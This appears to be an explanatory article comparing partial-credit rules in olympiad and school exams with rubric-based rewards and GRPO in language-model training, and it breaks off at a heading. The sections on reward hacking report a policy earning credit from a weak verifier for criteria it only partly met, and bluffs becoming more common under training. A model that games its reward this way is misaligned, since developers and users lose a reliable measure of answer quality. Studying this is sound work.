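# Partial credit in olympiad marking schemes and in reinforcement learning rewards

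## Marks and rewards: the basic ideas

Partial credit is what a marker gives for work that falls short of a complete, correct solution. Mathematics olympiads and school exams award it under written rules. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do something similar in training. They score a model's answers and adjust the model according to the scores. Many answers are only partly right, so they have to decide how much credit to give them.

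### Olympiad marks

The best-known olympiad is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students that began in Romania in 1959 with seven countries and now draws more than 110. The IMO's *What is IMO?* gives the format as two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and four and a half hours to solve them. Graders mark each problem from 0 to 7, so the highest possible total is 42. Every solution has to be a proof, so a correct final answer without an argument does not count as solving the problem. More than 600 students take part each year, and only a few of them, sometimes one or none, get all 42 points, so almost every contestant has something wrong or missing on at least one problem.

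A marking scheme is a written set of rules for how many marks each kind of progress on a problem earns. At the IMO, the markers, called coordinators, write the scheme before the exam. Evan Chen writes in *Contest Rules FAQs* that it covers the typical cases of progress, which leaves other cases to judgement when the coordinators meet each country's leaders to agree the scores. Chen has been a coordinator and, blogging as vEnhance, recalls that one first draft took almost a whole day. All the coordinators on that problem tried to solve it themselves, then met to go through the possible solutions. Having no student papers to work from is usually one of the hardest parts of the job, but most correct solutions to this problem resemble the official one, and the team could classify nearly all the optimal strategies in advance.

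Other olympiads work in much the same way. At the International Linguistics Olympiad, the group that grades a problem spends the weeks before the contest choosing the grading criteria and their weights, according to *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026).

For the IMO and the USA Mathematical Olympiad, Chen gives a rough key to the scale:

- 7: the contestant solved the problem.
- 6: there is a tiny slip, which the contestant could have repaired.
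- 5: there is a small gap or mistake, away from the centre of the argument.
- 2: the script contains a lot of genuine progress.
- 1: the script contains some significant, non-trivial progress.
- 0: the script contains busy work or special cases, however many pages of them.

Scores of 3 and 4 are rare and occur mainly on problems with two separate parts. A grader in effect decides first whether a script has all the main ideas. If it does, the grader starts from 7 and deducts points for flaws, and the olympiad shorthand for such a solution is "7−". If at least one main idea is missing, the grader starts from 0 and adds a little for progress, written "0+". A contestant's total is therefore about seven times the number of problems solved, give or take the small amount Chen calls "pocket change". Even for small scores, graders often do not add up points for separate steps.

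School exams tend to award marks step by step. For example, a four-mark question might ask where the line y = 2x + 3 meets the curve y = x². A plausible scheme gives one mark for setting x² equal to 2x + 3, one for rearranging this to x² − 2x − 3 = 0, one for the solutions x = 3 and x = −1, and one for the matching heights, 9 and 1. A student who sets up and rearranges the equation but cannot solve it gets two marks out of four. An olympiad contestant who gets stuck at what looks like the halfway point can expect 1 or 2 marks out of 7, and quite possibly 0.

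Partial credit works differently in school exams and olympiads largely because the questions are different. A school question tests a method the class has practised, so the examiner can list the steps beforehand, and each step a student completes is evidence that they learned something from the course. The difficulty of an olympiad problem usually lies in one or two ideas, and doing the routine work around them is weak evidence that the contestant would have found them.

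### Training a language model on scores

A language model produces text piece by piece, and picks each piece at random from a range of candidates, some far more probable than others. Two attempts at the same question will usually differ. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that training adjusts, and reinforcement learning is a way of adjusting them by trial and score. The model in training goes by the name of policy, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains; the word treats the model as a rule that produces answers with certain probabilities. The process runs in a loop:

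1. The policy receives a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and generates one or more answers to it.
2. A verifier scores each answer. The verifier is typically another language model, and it plays the marker's part. For simple cases an ordinary checking program will do. The score is the reward.
3. The training algorithm changes the weights slightly, so that answers like the high-scoring ones become likelier and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely.
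4. The loop starts again with new prompts and the slightly changed policy.

This loop does not need a model solution for the policy to copy. What the developers want from an answer can affect the weights only through the reward, so training does not select for anything the reward leaves out.

A common algorithm for the third step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in early 2024. nilenso's *Reinforcement Learning with GRPO* (2026) describes it as learning by comparing the rewards of several answers to one prompt. GRPO reinforces answers that score above the group's average and discourages those that score below it. An answer with a reward of 0.6 is therefore reinforced if most of the group got 0.3, but discouraged if most got 0.9. This is roughly like a teacher collecting sixteen attempts at one question from the same student and grading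 them on a curve.

Sixteen is a common number of attempts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, sampled 16 answers to each prompt when they trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, did the same on a much larger scale to improve the proof-writing of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Each training batch held 128 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 2,048 in all. From a larger collection, they kept only the 9,597 problems that the model had already solved in one, two or three of four tries. If a model always or never solves a problem, a right-or-wrong check tends to give all sixteen attempts the same score, so comparing them provides no training signal. Partial credit is attractive to people who train models because it can give different scores to sixteen failed attempts.

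### Right-or-wrong rewards and rubric rewards

The simplest reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A program compares the policy's final number with the known one, or runs the policy's code against a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it gives no credit for unfinished work. It also needs something to check against, and some tasks don't provide that: a doctor's advice has no answer key, and a proof has no final number that would settle whether the argument holds.

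For such tasks developers can use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for judging an answer. The verifier decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it, and a rubric reward is the score that comes out of those verdicts. In the plainest version, which Gunjal and colleagues write out as a formula, the reward is the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria:

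reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

A language model wrote a separate rubric for each prompt, with 7 to 20 criteria based on a reference answer. Each criterion had one of four labels, which set its weight: 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for a "pitfall" that the answer should avoid.

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a toddler's fever, and the rubric has four criteria. The answer should list the signs that call for urgent care (essential, 1.0), explain how to take the temperature properly (important, 0.7), mention fluids (optional, 0.3) and avoid recommending aspirin, which is dangerous for young children (pitfall, 0.9). An answer that lists the warning signs and doesn't recommend aspirin, but meets neither of the other criteria, earns 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9 out of 2.9, a reward of about 0.66. Adding a sentence about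 fluids would raise the reward to about 0.76. Under GRPO, that small difference is enough to make the longer answer more likely next time.

Gunjal and colleagues point out that a right-or-wrong reward fits the same formula, as a rubric with a single criterion, "the answer is correct". The algorithm that updates the weights can also stay the same, but with a longer rubric the reward depends more on the criteria someone chose and on how a verifier applies them. Relying on them more can improve results. On HealthBench, a test built on 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, their best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model they had trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 ratings. The best model's reward was a single overall rating from a judge given the whole rubric, rather than a score calculated with the formula.

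One risk is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward while the quality it was supposed to measure stays flat or falls. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a stricter definition from Skalse and colleagues (2022), under which the true objective has to get worse. Neither definition requires intent to cheat. If the verifier tends to pass a certain kind of faulty answer, the training algorithm will make that kind of answer more common, because it reinforces whatever scores well.

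In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) describe a policy that earned credit for criteria it had only partly met. They trained it on medical questions with a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, as the verifier, and had three stronger models judge the same answers against the same rubrics. The weak verifier's most frequent error was to pass a criterion that required two things when the answer contained only one. At regular intervals, the researchers checked the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. The three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% by the end, while the weak verifier's reward kept rising.

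### Measuring a candidate and changing one

A marking scheme and a rubric reward both turn unfinished work into a number. After an olympiad, a jury uses the marks to set the medal boundaries, and a student may decide to work on geometry for a year because of them. In training, an algorithm immediately uses the reward to change the model's weights.

An exam measures a candidate, whereas a reward changes the model being trained. The difference is clearest when the marker makes a mistake. Chen notes that when a student writes "it's easy to see" before a claim, the grader has to ask whether the student understands why it is true or is bluffing. If the grader is too generous, the student's total is a point or two too high, but the student's knowledge of mathematics doesn't change. If a verifier makes the same mistake in training, the update makes the bluff slightly more probable. The next round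 of answers then contains a few more bluffs for the same verifier to mark.

Exams change students, since schools teach with the marking scheme in mind. But the change takes years, and it comes about through teachers and students who have some idea what the marks are for.

### Full marks at IMO 2026

The strongest models now earn full marks on IMO problems, not just partial credit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports four solutions to each of the six problems of July 2026. A panel of three other models accepted all 24. Human experts marked one solution per problem and gave each 7 out of 7, for a total of 42 points, when the gold-medal cutoff was 29. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, also announced perfect scores.

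Partial credit matters more for weaker models, harder problems and tasks that can't be checked as cleanly. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) covers runs of five models on the same contest, under a strict standard that gives 7 for a complete argument and 0 if any step it relies on is unproved. None of the 18 runs by models below the frontier solved Problem 3. The Nemotron system of Moshkov and colleagues entered the contest officially and scored 30, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Two separate sets of model judges had put the total at about 32. They agreed with the official graders on the four solved problems, and the extra points all came from Problems 3 and 6.

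## How olympiad and exam schemes value unfinished work

### The gap in the olympiad scale

Olympiad graders mostly give scores near the top or bottom of the seven-point scale. For example, at the 2026 ELMO, a contest at the American olympiad training camp, the 37 contestants received 222 scores across six problems. Of these, 132 were 0, 1 or 2, nine were 3, none were 4 or 5, and 81 were 6 or 7 (ELMO, 2026).

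The graders leave this gap on purpose. In *Guidance for problem captains*, Chen (2025) explains why to the people who write marking schemes for the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), an online contest he runs. With the gap, a student who beats another by more than a few points has almost certainly solved more problems, and the result depends little on the quirks of a particular scheme. If half-finished solutions routinely earned 3 or 4 points, a total of 14 could mean two solved problems, one solved and two half-finished, or four half-finished.

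Graders do use the middle scores, giving a 3 or 4 when they can't decide whether a student has essentially solved the problem. Sometimes a script contains so much of the solution that it's hard to see how the student failed to finish, but the proof isn't there. The 2019 USEMO scheme for an easy geometry problem gave 4 points to solutions that were complete except for one step, which they didn't justify at all. At the 2026 IMO, two of the six contestants on one national team got 4 on Problem 3, according to the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026).

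### Scores that are not sums

To keep scores for partial solutions well below those for complete ones, graders need rules other than addition. Some problems have two halves, such as finding the largest possible value of something and then proving that nothing larger is possible. For these, graders often use a rule they call "2 + 2 = 7". Either half alone earns 2 points, and both together earn 7, so completing the second half adds 5 points.

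Suppose one contestant solves half of each of two such problems, and another solves one completely but makes no progress on the other. If each half were worth 3.5, they would tie at 7. Under "2 + 2 = 7", the contestant with the complete solution wins 7 to 4. The numbers vary with the problem. Chen has also seen "1 + 1 = 7", which is harsher, and "3 + 5 = 7", where the two halves are worth more separately than together.

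Small observations get similar treatment. A problem may have three or four natural starting points, each worth 1 or 2 points, and markers often give an unfinished script only the largest of these scores. Observations worth 1, 1, 1 and 2 points then earn 2 points instead of 5. A score of 5 is for a solution with a small gap, and a contestant who has made all four observations may still be far from solving the problem.

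Graders apply deductions only to solutions that are otherwise complete. Chen gives the example of the base case in a proof by induction, which shows that a statement holds in the first case and that each case implies the next. The first case is usually trivial, and proving it alone doesn't necessarily earn a point, even though a contestant who forgets it in an otherwise complete proof may lose one.

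That would be impossible in an additive scheme, where a step has one fixed value. Leaving the step out of a good script loses as many marks as including it in a bad one gains. The weighted sum that Gunjal and colleagues used as a training reward is additive. Olympiad graders let the value of a step depend on what else is in the script, because the same few lines can be the last detail of a proof or an easy exercise that doesn't lead to one.

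If a complete solution has several flaws, graders often apply only the largest deduction, which keeps solved problems in the upper range. The scheme for Problem 2 of USEMO 2019 instead added its deductions: 1 point for a wrong answer, 1 for a minor error and 2 for a more serious error with an easy fix. A solution with one of each would score 3, below the usual range for a solved problem. Because practice varies by problem, Chen tells authors to write down how their items combine.

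Authors also have to decide what counts as an item. Chen's method is to solve the problem, read the official solution and any available student solutions, and list the main milestones. The list also includes weaker versions of each milestone, claims that students might guess without proof, and common omissions in complete solutions. The author tries the items on real scripts before fixing the points, and discusses the points with the other graders so that marking is about equally generous across all six problems.

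Most easy work earns no points. USEMO graders usually give nothing for special cases unless their ideas lead to the full solution or they make up a substantial part of the problem. Graders also try not to give points for naming a theorem, because an item such as "1 point for mentioning Z theorem" would reward students for listing theorems. Chen prefers an item that requires the student to apply the theorem to a particular object and draw a particular conclusion.

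### Two USEMO schemes worked through

Problem 3 of USEMO 2020 is a hard geometry problem about three circles built from a triangle. Each pair of circles has a common chord, the segment between the two points where they cross. Contestants had to prove that the three chords, extended if necessary, meet at a single point on a certain line. The scheme that Chen reprints has four main items, simplified here:

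- (a) 1 point for proving where two helper points, P and Q, come from.
- (b) 1 point for proving that a point T lies on the line of one common chord.
- (c) 2 points for proving that another point, D, lies on the same line.
- (d) 0 points for remarking that a certain centre, where the three chords turn out to meet, is on the required line.

Two points determine a line, so (b) and (c) together locate one chord. The same argument locates the other two chords, and the remark in (d) finishes the proof. A contestant can earn the points for (b) and (c) without (a) by assuming a reasonable description of P and Q. A contestant who earns none of the four can still get 1 point for stating, without proof, the key facts about P, Q and the chord.

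The points for the four items are added together unless a contestant has all of them, in which case the score is 7 instead of 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 4. A contestant with (a), (b) and (c) gets 4 points under a literal reading of the scheme, and adding the fourth item, a remark worth 0 points by itself, raises the score to 7. The remark presumably earns nothing alone because a contestant who has proved none of the other items can make it just as easily.

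In Problem 2 of USEMO 2021, a number theory problem, contestants had to find every whole number n for which 2ⁿ − 1 has exactly n divisors. For example, n = 4 works because 2⁴ − 1 = 15 has the four divisors 1, 3, 5 and 15. The solutions are 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 and 32.

One official solution writes n as a power of 2 times an odd number m, and splits 2ⁿ − 1 into factors. Proving that one of the factors must be a perfect square earns 2 points. Going on to prove that m is 1 or 3 earns 3, and a complete solution earns 7. Listing the correct answers, ruling out odd values of n, or writing down the factors earns 0 on its own.

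The scheme also deducts 1 point each for flaws such as never mentioning that the listed numbers work, or using a fact about which numbers are squares without proving it. Neither partial credits nor deductions are added together, so an incomplete solution receives only the points for its largest item, and a complete one receives 7 minus its largest deduction. Deductions don't apply to solutions that score 2 or less.

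The table gives the scores of three imagined scripts on each problem, under the published rule and under a plain sum. For a fair comparison, a complete solution must also earn 7 under the plain sum. On the geometry problem, every item is therefore multiplied by 7/4, which makes the items worth 1.75, 1.75, 3.5 and 0. On the number theory problem, the plain sum gives 2 points for the square, 3 for the values of m and the remaining 2 for finishing, and subtracts every deduction.

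| Problem | Imagined script | Published rule | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020/3 | Proves (a) and makes the remark in (d) | 1 | 1.75 |
| 2020/3 | Proves (a) and (c) | 3 | 5.25 |
| 2020/3 | Has all four items | 7 | 7 |
| 2021/2 | Proves that one factor is a square, then stops; never mentions that any listed numbers work | 2 | 1 |
| 2021/2 | Proves that m is 1 or 3 and checks the seven numbers, but can't rule out others | 3 | 5 |
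| 2021/2 | Complete, but uses the fact about squares without proof and never mentions that the listed numbers work | 6 | 5 |

On the geometry problem, the plain sum gives 5.25 to a contestant who hasn't located any of the chords, slightly more than the 5 a grader might give a finished proof with a small gap. On the number theory problem, it gives an unfinished proof the same score as a finished one with two minor omissions, while the published rule puts them 3 points apart.

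Two of the three number theory scripts score higher under the published rule, though. The beginner who found the square keeps both points, because failing to check the answers hardly matters when most of the proof is missing. The near-perfect solution loses 1 point rather than 2.

Both schemes allow a score of 3 for unfinished work, so even USEMO's authors don't treat 2 as an absolute limit.

### Marks for steps in school exams

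School examiners mostly do add up points for steps, but their schemes contain some exceptions of their own. AQA's *Notes and guidance* (2024), written by an English exam board for teachers of a further mathematics certificate, describes three basic kinds of mark:

- A method mark (M) is for a correct method that could lead to the right answer.
- An accuracy mark (A) is for a correct result that follows from a correct method.
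- An independent mark (B) doesn't depend on method, and suits questions that ask for a fact or a reason.

In one example, students have to reach the equation 2x³ = 6.75 and solve it. The scheme gives a method mark for 2x³, another for x³ = 3.375 and an accuracy mark for the answer, 1.5. A student who writes 2x³ = 6.75 and then answers 0.945 gets one mark out of three. A student who writes x³ = 3.375 and then answers 1.125, apparently by dividing by 3 instead of taking the cube root, gets two marks, because x³ = 3.375 could only have come from 2x³ = 6.75. A student who writes x² = 3.375 gets none.

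Independent marks are simpler. For a circle with centre (−7, 4) and radius 6, a student who gives the right centre and a radius of 36 gets one mark out of two. A student who shows a correct method for the centre but writes it as (7, −4) gets no mark for the centre.

The mark for x³ = 3.375 is a dependent mark, which a student can earn only after earning a named earlier mark. Dependent marks stop students from getting credit for a late step without the argument that supports it. As with "2 + 2 = 7", the value of one piece of work depends on another, but here the dependence is between single steps rather than across a whole problem. Examiners also give follow-through marks for correct work that starts from the student's own earlier error.

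School examiners sometimes award only the largest item as well. AQA gives special-case marks for common misreadings that still involve some worthwhile mathematics. In one question, the student should add 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 and 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 to get 144. A student who multiplies them instead gets 2,880, which earns two special-case marks. Writing down 120 normally earns one method mark, but if the final answer is 2,880, the examiner awards two marks in total, not three.

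Qualifications Scotland's *2026 Mathematics* (2026), the marking instructions for the non-calculator paper of the Higher exam, tells markers to use "positive marking", in which candidates earn marks for the skills and understanding they show and lose none for errors or omissions. Each listed step is worth one mark, with no half marks.

One four-mark question asks candidates to solve log₂x + log₂(x + 2) = 3. They should combine the logarithms, rewrite the equation as x(x + 2) = 2³, turn this into a standard quadratic equation, and solve it, discarding the negative answer. A candidate who takes 2³ to be 6 misses the second mark but can still get the other three. A candidate who just crosses out the logarithm and writes x(x + 2) = 3 gets only one mark, even if they solve the resulting quadratic perfectly. Although marks are never deducted, the last two are available only to candidates who reached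 their quadratic by applying the rules for logarithms.

The rule against deductions has a limited effect on scores. If a question has four steps and a candidate misses one, the score is 3 whether the marker counts up from 0 or down from 4. Qualifications Scotland says a candidate who makes a trivial error loses "the opportunity to gain a mark". The rule does matter when a candidate writes something wrong that isn't one of the steps. For instance, Scottish markers normally ignore working that comes after a correct answer, so a candidate who keeps writing can't usually lose marks already earned.

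USEMO graders also protect weak scripts from deductions, as the number theory scheme shows. But the larger difference is that a Scottish candidate usually gets a mark for one listed step, whatever happens in the rest of the question.

The schemes differ most in how they treat a correct answer without working. AQA normally gives it full marks, unless the question tells students to prove something or show their working. Qualifications Scotland normally gives it no marks. The two USEMO schemes for problems that ask for an answer, from 2019 and 2021, give 0 for the answer alone, which makes sense because contestants can often guess it from small cases.

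### The Putnam and programming contests

The gap is even wider in the Putnam Competition, a yearly contest for university students in North America with twelve problems worth 10 points each. In Kedlaya, Savitt and Walden's *A Conversation About the Putnam Competition*, an edited discussion from December 2017, Kedlaya explains that graders give only 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 or 10 points, with very rare exceptions. Walden adds that scores from 3 to 7 were once against the rules and are now only discouraged.

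Kedlaya understood the scale's main purpose to be speed. Putnam graders had about 3,000 papers to grade in a weekend, compared with about 500 for the USA Mathematical Olympiad and its junior version, and each extra possible score slows the grader's decision. The scale also suits the problems. Contestants have an average of half an hour for each problem, which usually has one key idea. Those who find it and write it up properly generally score 8 to 10, while the others generally score 0 to 2.

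Graders seldom departed from the scale in December 2025. MAA's *2025 Putnam Announcement of Winners* (2026) lists every score of the top 507 participants. Of their 3,556 scored answers, only 139 got between 3 and 7, and none got 5 or 6. Of those 139, 118 were 3s on the first two problems, A1 and A2.

Putnam totals therefore cluster. The ranking table implies that 353 participants finished with exactly 10 points, the value of one perfect solution, and only 12 finished with 6 or 7. A few of the 10s may be an 8 on one problem plus two points from others, but a Putnam total is close to a count of solved problems.

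Computers can mark programming contests because a program either gives the right output or doesn't. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, builds partial credit into each task by dividing it into subtasks. Some subtasks, for example, limit the size of the input so that a slow program can pass. Under the IOI's 2026 contest rules, the score for a subtask is normally the lowest score on any of its test cases, so a program that fails one of twenty test cases gets nothing for that subtask. The subtask scores add up to a maximum of 100 for the task.

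Under this scoring, everything has to work within a subtask, and subtask scores are added together. Contestants can submit several programs and keep their best score on each subtask. If one program gets 30 and 10 on two subtasks and another gets 0 and 40, the contestant gets 70 points, while each program alone would get 40.

The method depends on tasks that divide into sensible pieces. The IOI's *ISC procedures and policies*, the working rules of its scientific committee, include "subtaskability", or how many different subtasks a proposal allows, among the criteria for choosing tasks. Other contests don't use subtasks. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), as *IOI Strategy* points out, a team gets credit for a problem only if it solves the whole problem.

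### Strict or generous marking

Graders disagree about how much unfinished work should be worth, and Chen says their standards are partly a matter of national culture. American graders are traditionally among the strictest, while those at the IMO and the Romanian Master of Mathematics are more generous. Chen favours strictness, mainly because he thinks it ranks contestants more fairly.

Chen's argument uses two imagined contestants. Alice solves Problem 1 and gets 7 points. Bob solves nothing but finishes ahead of her, with more than 7 points in partial credit on Problems 1 and 3. In another version, each of them solves two problems, but Bob has a lenient grader on a third and wins by 19 to 14. Chen says he has seen similar cases many times. If graders limit every unfinished solution to about 2 points, the outcome depends much less on who wrote each problem's marking scheme.

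Something close to the first case occurred at IMO 2025. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2025) lists a contestant with 3, 1, 0, 3, 1 and 0 on the six problems. This contestant scored 8 points without solving a problem, one more than a contestant with a single perfect solution and nothing else. With a limit of 2 points per unsolved problem, the total would have been 6. The limit wouldn't always keep such totals below 7, since 2 points on all six problems would still make 12, but few contestants make real progress on every problem without solving any.

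Whether 8 points was too many depends on what the contest is for. Someone could reasonably think that progress on four problems shows more ability than solving one easy problem. Chen assumes that an olympiad should measure how many problems people can solve. Most graders seem to agree, but comparing Alice's total with Bob's can't show that this assumption is right.

The usual argument for generous partial credit is that low scores discourage students. The Putnam shows how low scores can get on a strict scale. MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) gives an average of about 10 points out of 120 and a median of 2. Its ranking table shows that about 1,700 of the 4,329 participants, or 40%, scored 0. These zeros are disheartening, and they also don't distinguish a student who nearly found an idea from one who wrote nothing useful. That may not matter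 for choosing the winners, but it matters to most participants.

Under strict marking, a grader who is unsure whether a script counts as solved must also choose between about 2 points and about 5. In an additive scheme, a disagreement over one step usually changes the score by a point. The large gap under strict marking is a good reason to keep 3 and 4 available for doubtful cases.

Chen has some sympathy with the worry about discouragement, but he is also concerned about score inflation. Writing as vEnhance in *Against exploitable rubrics* (2024), he grudgingly accepts some softer marking on Problems 1 and 4, the easiest on each day of the IMO. He would rather have four problems a day, two of them easy, to give beginners twice as many chances to solve something. This seems better than extra partial credit because beginners would still earn their points by solving problems. But the exam would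 have to be longer or contestants would have less time per problem, and Chen doesn't expect the IMO to change its format.

In the same post, vEnhance says that older IMO schemes often gave only 2 points for either half of a problem, but that he increasingly sees schemes that divide the 7 points into chunks and add up the ones a student earns. This usually gives unfinished work more credit. In 2018, the scheme for Problem 2 gave a point for proving that a term of a sequence could not be zero. He also objects that such schemes reward students for hunting for marks, which is a separate issue from whether they rank students fairly.

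This is one coordinator's view, and he is openly annoyed by the trend. He wrote most of the post in February 2023, before he coordinated at the 2024 and 2025 contests. As far as he knows, the IMO's schemes aren't public, so outsiders can't count how many are additive. The 3s and 4s in the 2025 and 2026 results fit his account, but graders have always given some middle scores. A handful from two national teams is too few to tell whether such scores have become more common.

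## Reward shaping and credit for progress

### When every attempt scores zero

The Putnam can still rank its strongest students even though many students score zero. Zeros are a bigger problem in training, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer in a group scores 0.

*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a pass/fail reward gave each answer either 20 points or nothing. The policy wrote six answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Only 21 of the 6,000 answers passed, so for at least 979 prompts, all six answers got zero. Some failing answers scored about 0.9 out of 1 on the rubric but got the same reward as the worst answers. Under two graded rewards, 62.2% of answers earned some points, and scores differed among the six answers to most prompts.

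A rubric helps here because it allows more than two scores. With three yes-or-no criteria worth 1, 2 and 4 points, an answer can get any of eight totals. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues argue in *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) that these extra levels matter most early in training, when most answers are poor and the algorithm needs to tell them apart. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on rubrics drawn from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The model reached 71.7% of the available reward on rubrics it hadn't trained on, and it improved on four reasoning tests from outside the collection. But improving on the untrained model doesn't show that partial credit was responsible, since a right-or-wrong reward might have done as well.

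### What GRPO does with small marks

GRPO converts each score into an advantage, a number that sets how strongly the update reinforces an answer or, if it is negative, discourages it. The formula is:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's scores are. Programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose a policy attempts an olympiad problem eight times without solving it and gets the marks 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 0, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.696, so the attempt with 2 marks has an advantage of (2 − 0.625) ÷ 0.696, or about 1.98. On another problem, one attempt gets 7 marks and the other seven get 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 2.315, so the complete solution has an advantage of about 2.65.

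The failed proof gets about three-quarters as much reinforcement as the solution, although an olympiad grader gave it less than a third of the marks. The table adds a few more groups and shows what the advantages would be if the algorithm subtracted the mean but didn't divide.

| Marks in the group | Answer | GRPO advantage | Without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight 0s | any | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 0, 1, 0 | the 2 | 1.98 | 1.38 |
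| One 1, seven 0s | the 1 | 2.65 | 0.88 |
| One 7, seven 0s | the 7 | 2.65 | 6.13 |
| One 7, one 2, six 0s | the 7 | 2.54 | 5.88 |
| One 7, one 2, six 0s | the 2 | 0.38 | 0.88 |

An attempt that earns one mark in a group with seven zeros gets exactly the same advantage as a perfect solution would, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the marks. Making partial credit smaller therefore doesn't help in a group with no complete solution, where cutting every partial mark to a tenth of its value would leave the advantages unchanged.

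GRPO keeps the olympiad gap between failures and solutions when both are in the same group, as the last two rows show, but largely loses it when they are in different groups. A policy that rarely solves anything will get most of its training from failures, and each group of failures will change the weights about as much as a group with a success. GRPO also magnifies the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier wrongly awards 1 mark to one of eight worthless proofs, that proof gets an advantage of 2.65.

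Developers can partly avoid this by choosing suitable problems. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, trained a small model with GRPO on olympiad proofs marked from 0 to 7. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, with points for milestones, a list of claims that earn nothing, and limits such as a maximum of 5 for a proof with a particular gap. The researchers left out problems that the model never solved or solved at least 70% of the time. With 16 attempts per problem, only 2–3% of problems had no successful attempt. A partly correct proof was therefore nearly always compared with a successful one in the same group, which made its reward relatively small. Leaving out the unsolved problems seems sensible, particularly since one scheme gave 4 points for a single milestone, but it also meant that the policy got no partial credit on the hardest problems, where partial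 credit was all it could have learned from.

### Leaving out the division

Another remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed this after finding that the division gives some questions more weight than others. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, very easy and very hard questions get more weight, because nearly all their answers get the same score and the standard deviation is small. This variant is known as Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right".

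An older method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that RLOO is the same as Dr. GRPO apart from a constant factor, which is 8/7 for eight answers. Under RLOO, the proof with 2 marks would get 1.57 and the lone solution would get 7, which restores the gap between them.

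A third variant, DAPO, drops groups whose scores are all equal (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). This avoids wasted effort but doesn't restore the gap, because a group of failures with marks of 0, 1 and 2 has unequal scores, so DAPO keeps it.

The choice between these methods matters much less when rewards are right-or-wrong. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* that, for groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation then changes the relative size of the updates by a factor of at most 1.51. This is because the standard deviation of eight such scores is always between 0.33 and 0.5, unless they are all equal. With whole marks from 0 to 7, it can be anywhere from 0.33 to 3.5, a more than tenfold range.

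Researchers were training models to recommend films and books, using Reddit threads in which several people had answered the same request. One possible reward for a title was the share of those people who had named it. Because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, a title that one person out of 40 had named could get the same advantage as a title that all 40 had named. In one run with this reward, the policy diverged after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally with the same reward and an added control on list length, so the researchers describe the fortyfold inflation as a worst case. At that model's size, dividing by the standard deviation even improved the results.

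Other experiments favour leaving out the division when rewards are graded. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing it improved both the quality and the variety of answers when the scores came from a noisy reward model, but made little difference on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. In *AlphaBet* (2026), a model learned to forecast events, with a reward that is highest on average for honest probabilities. The division made the model's probabilities too extreme. Removing it improved them, and the model's first choice was right about as often.

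For olympiad-style marks from a fallible verifier, leaving out the division seems the better default, because it keeps the scheme's mark values and doesn't inflate small marking errors. However, the policy then learns more slowly from problems on which it earns only a mark or two.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

People who trained robots and game-playing programs had to deal with rare rewards long before language models. One remedy is reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate progress so that the robot or program can start learning before its first full success.

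Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent got a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned rewards on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

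Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give a simpler version, in which a bicycle moves along a row of four positions that leads to a goal. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move along the row and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, someone adds 3 points for each step forward. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back. Repeating this forever earns more than reaching the goal, which gives 100 points only once.

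The solution is to take the 3 points away when the bicycle goes back. Going forward and back then earns 2 − 4 = −2 points, the same as with no bonus.

### The shaping theorem

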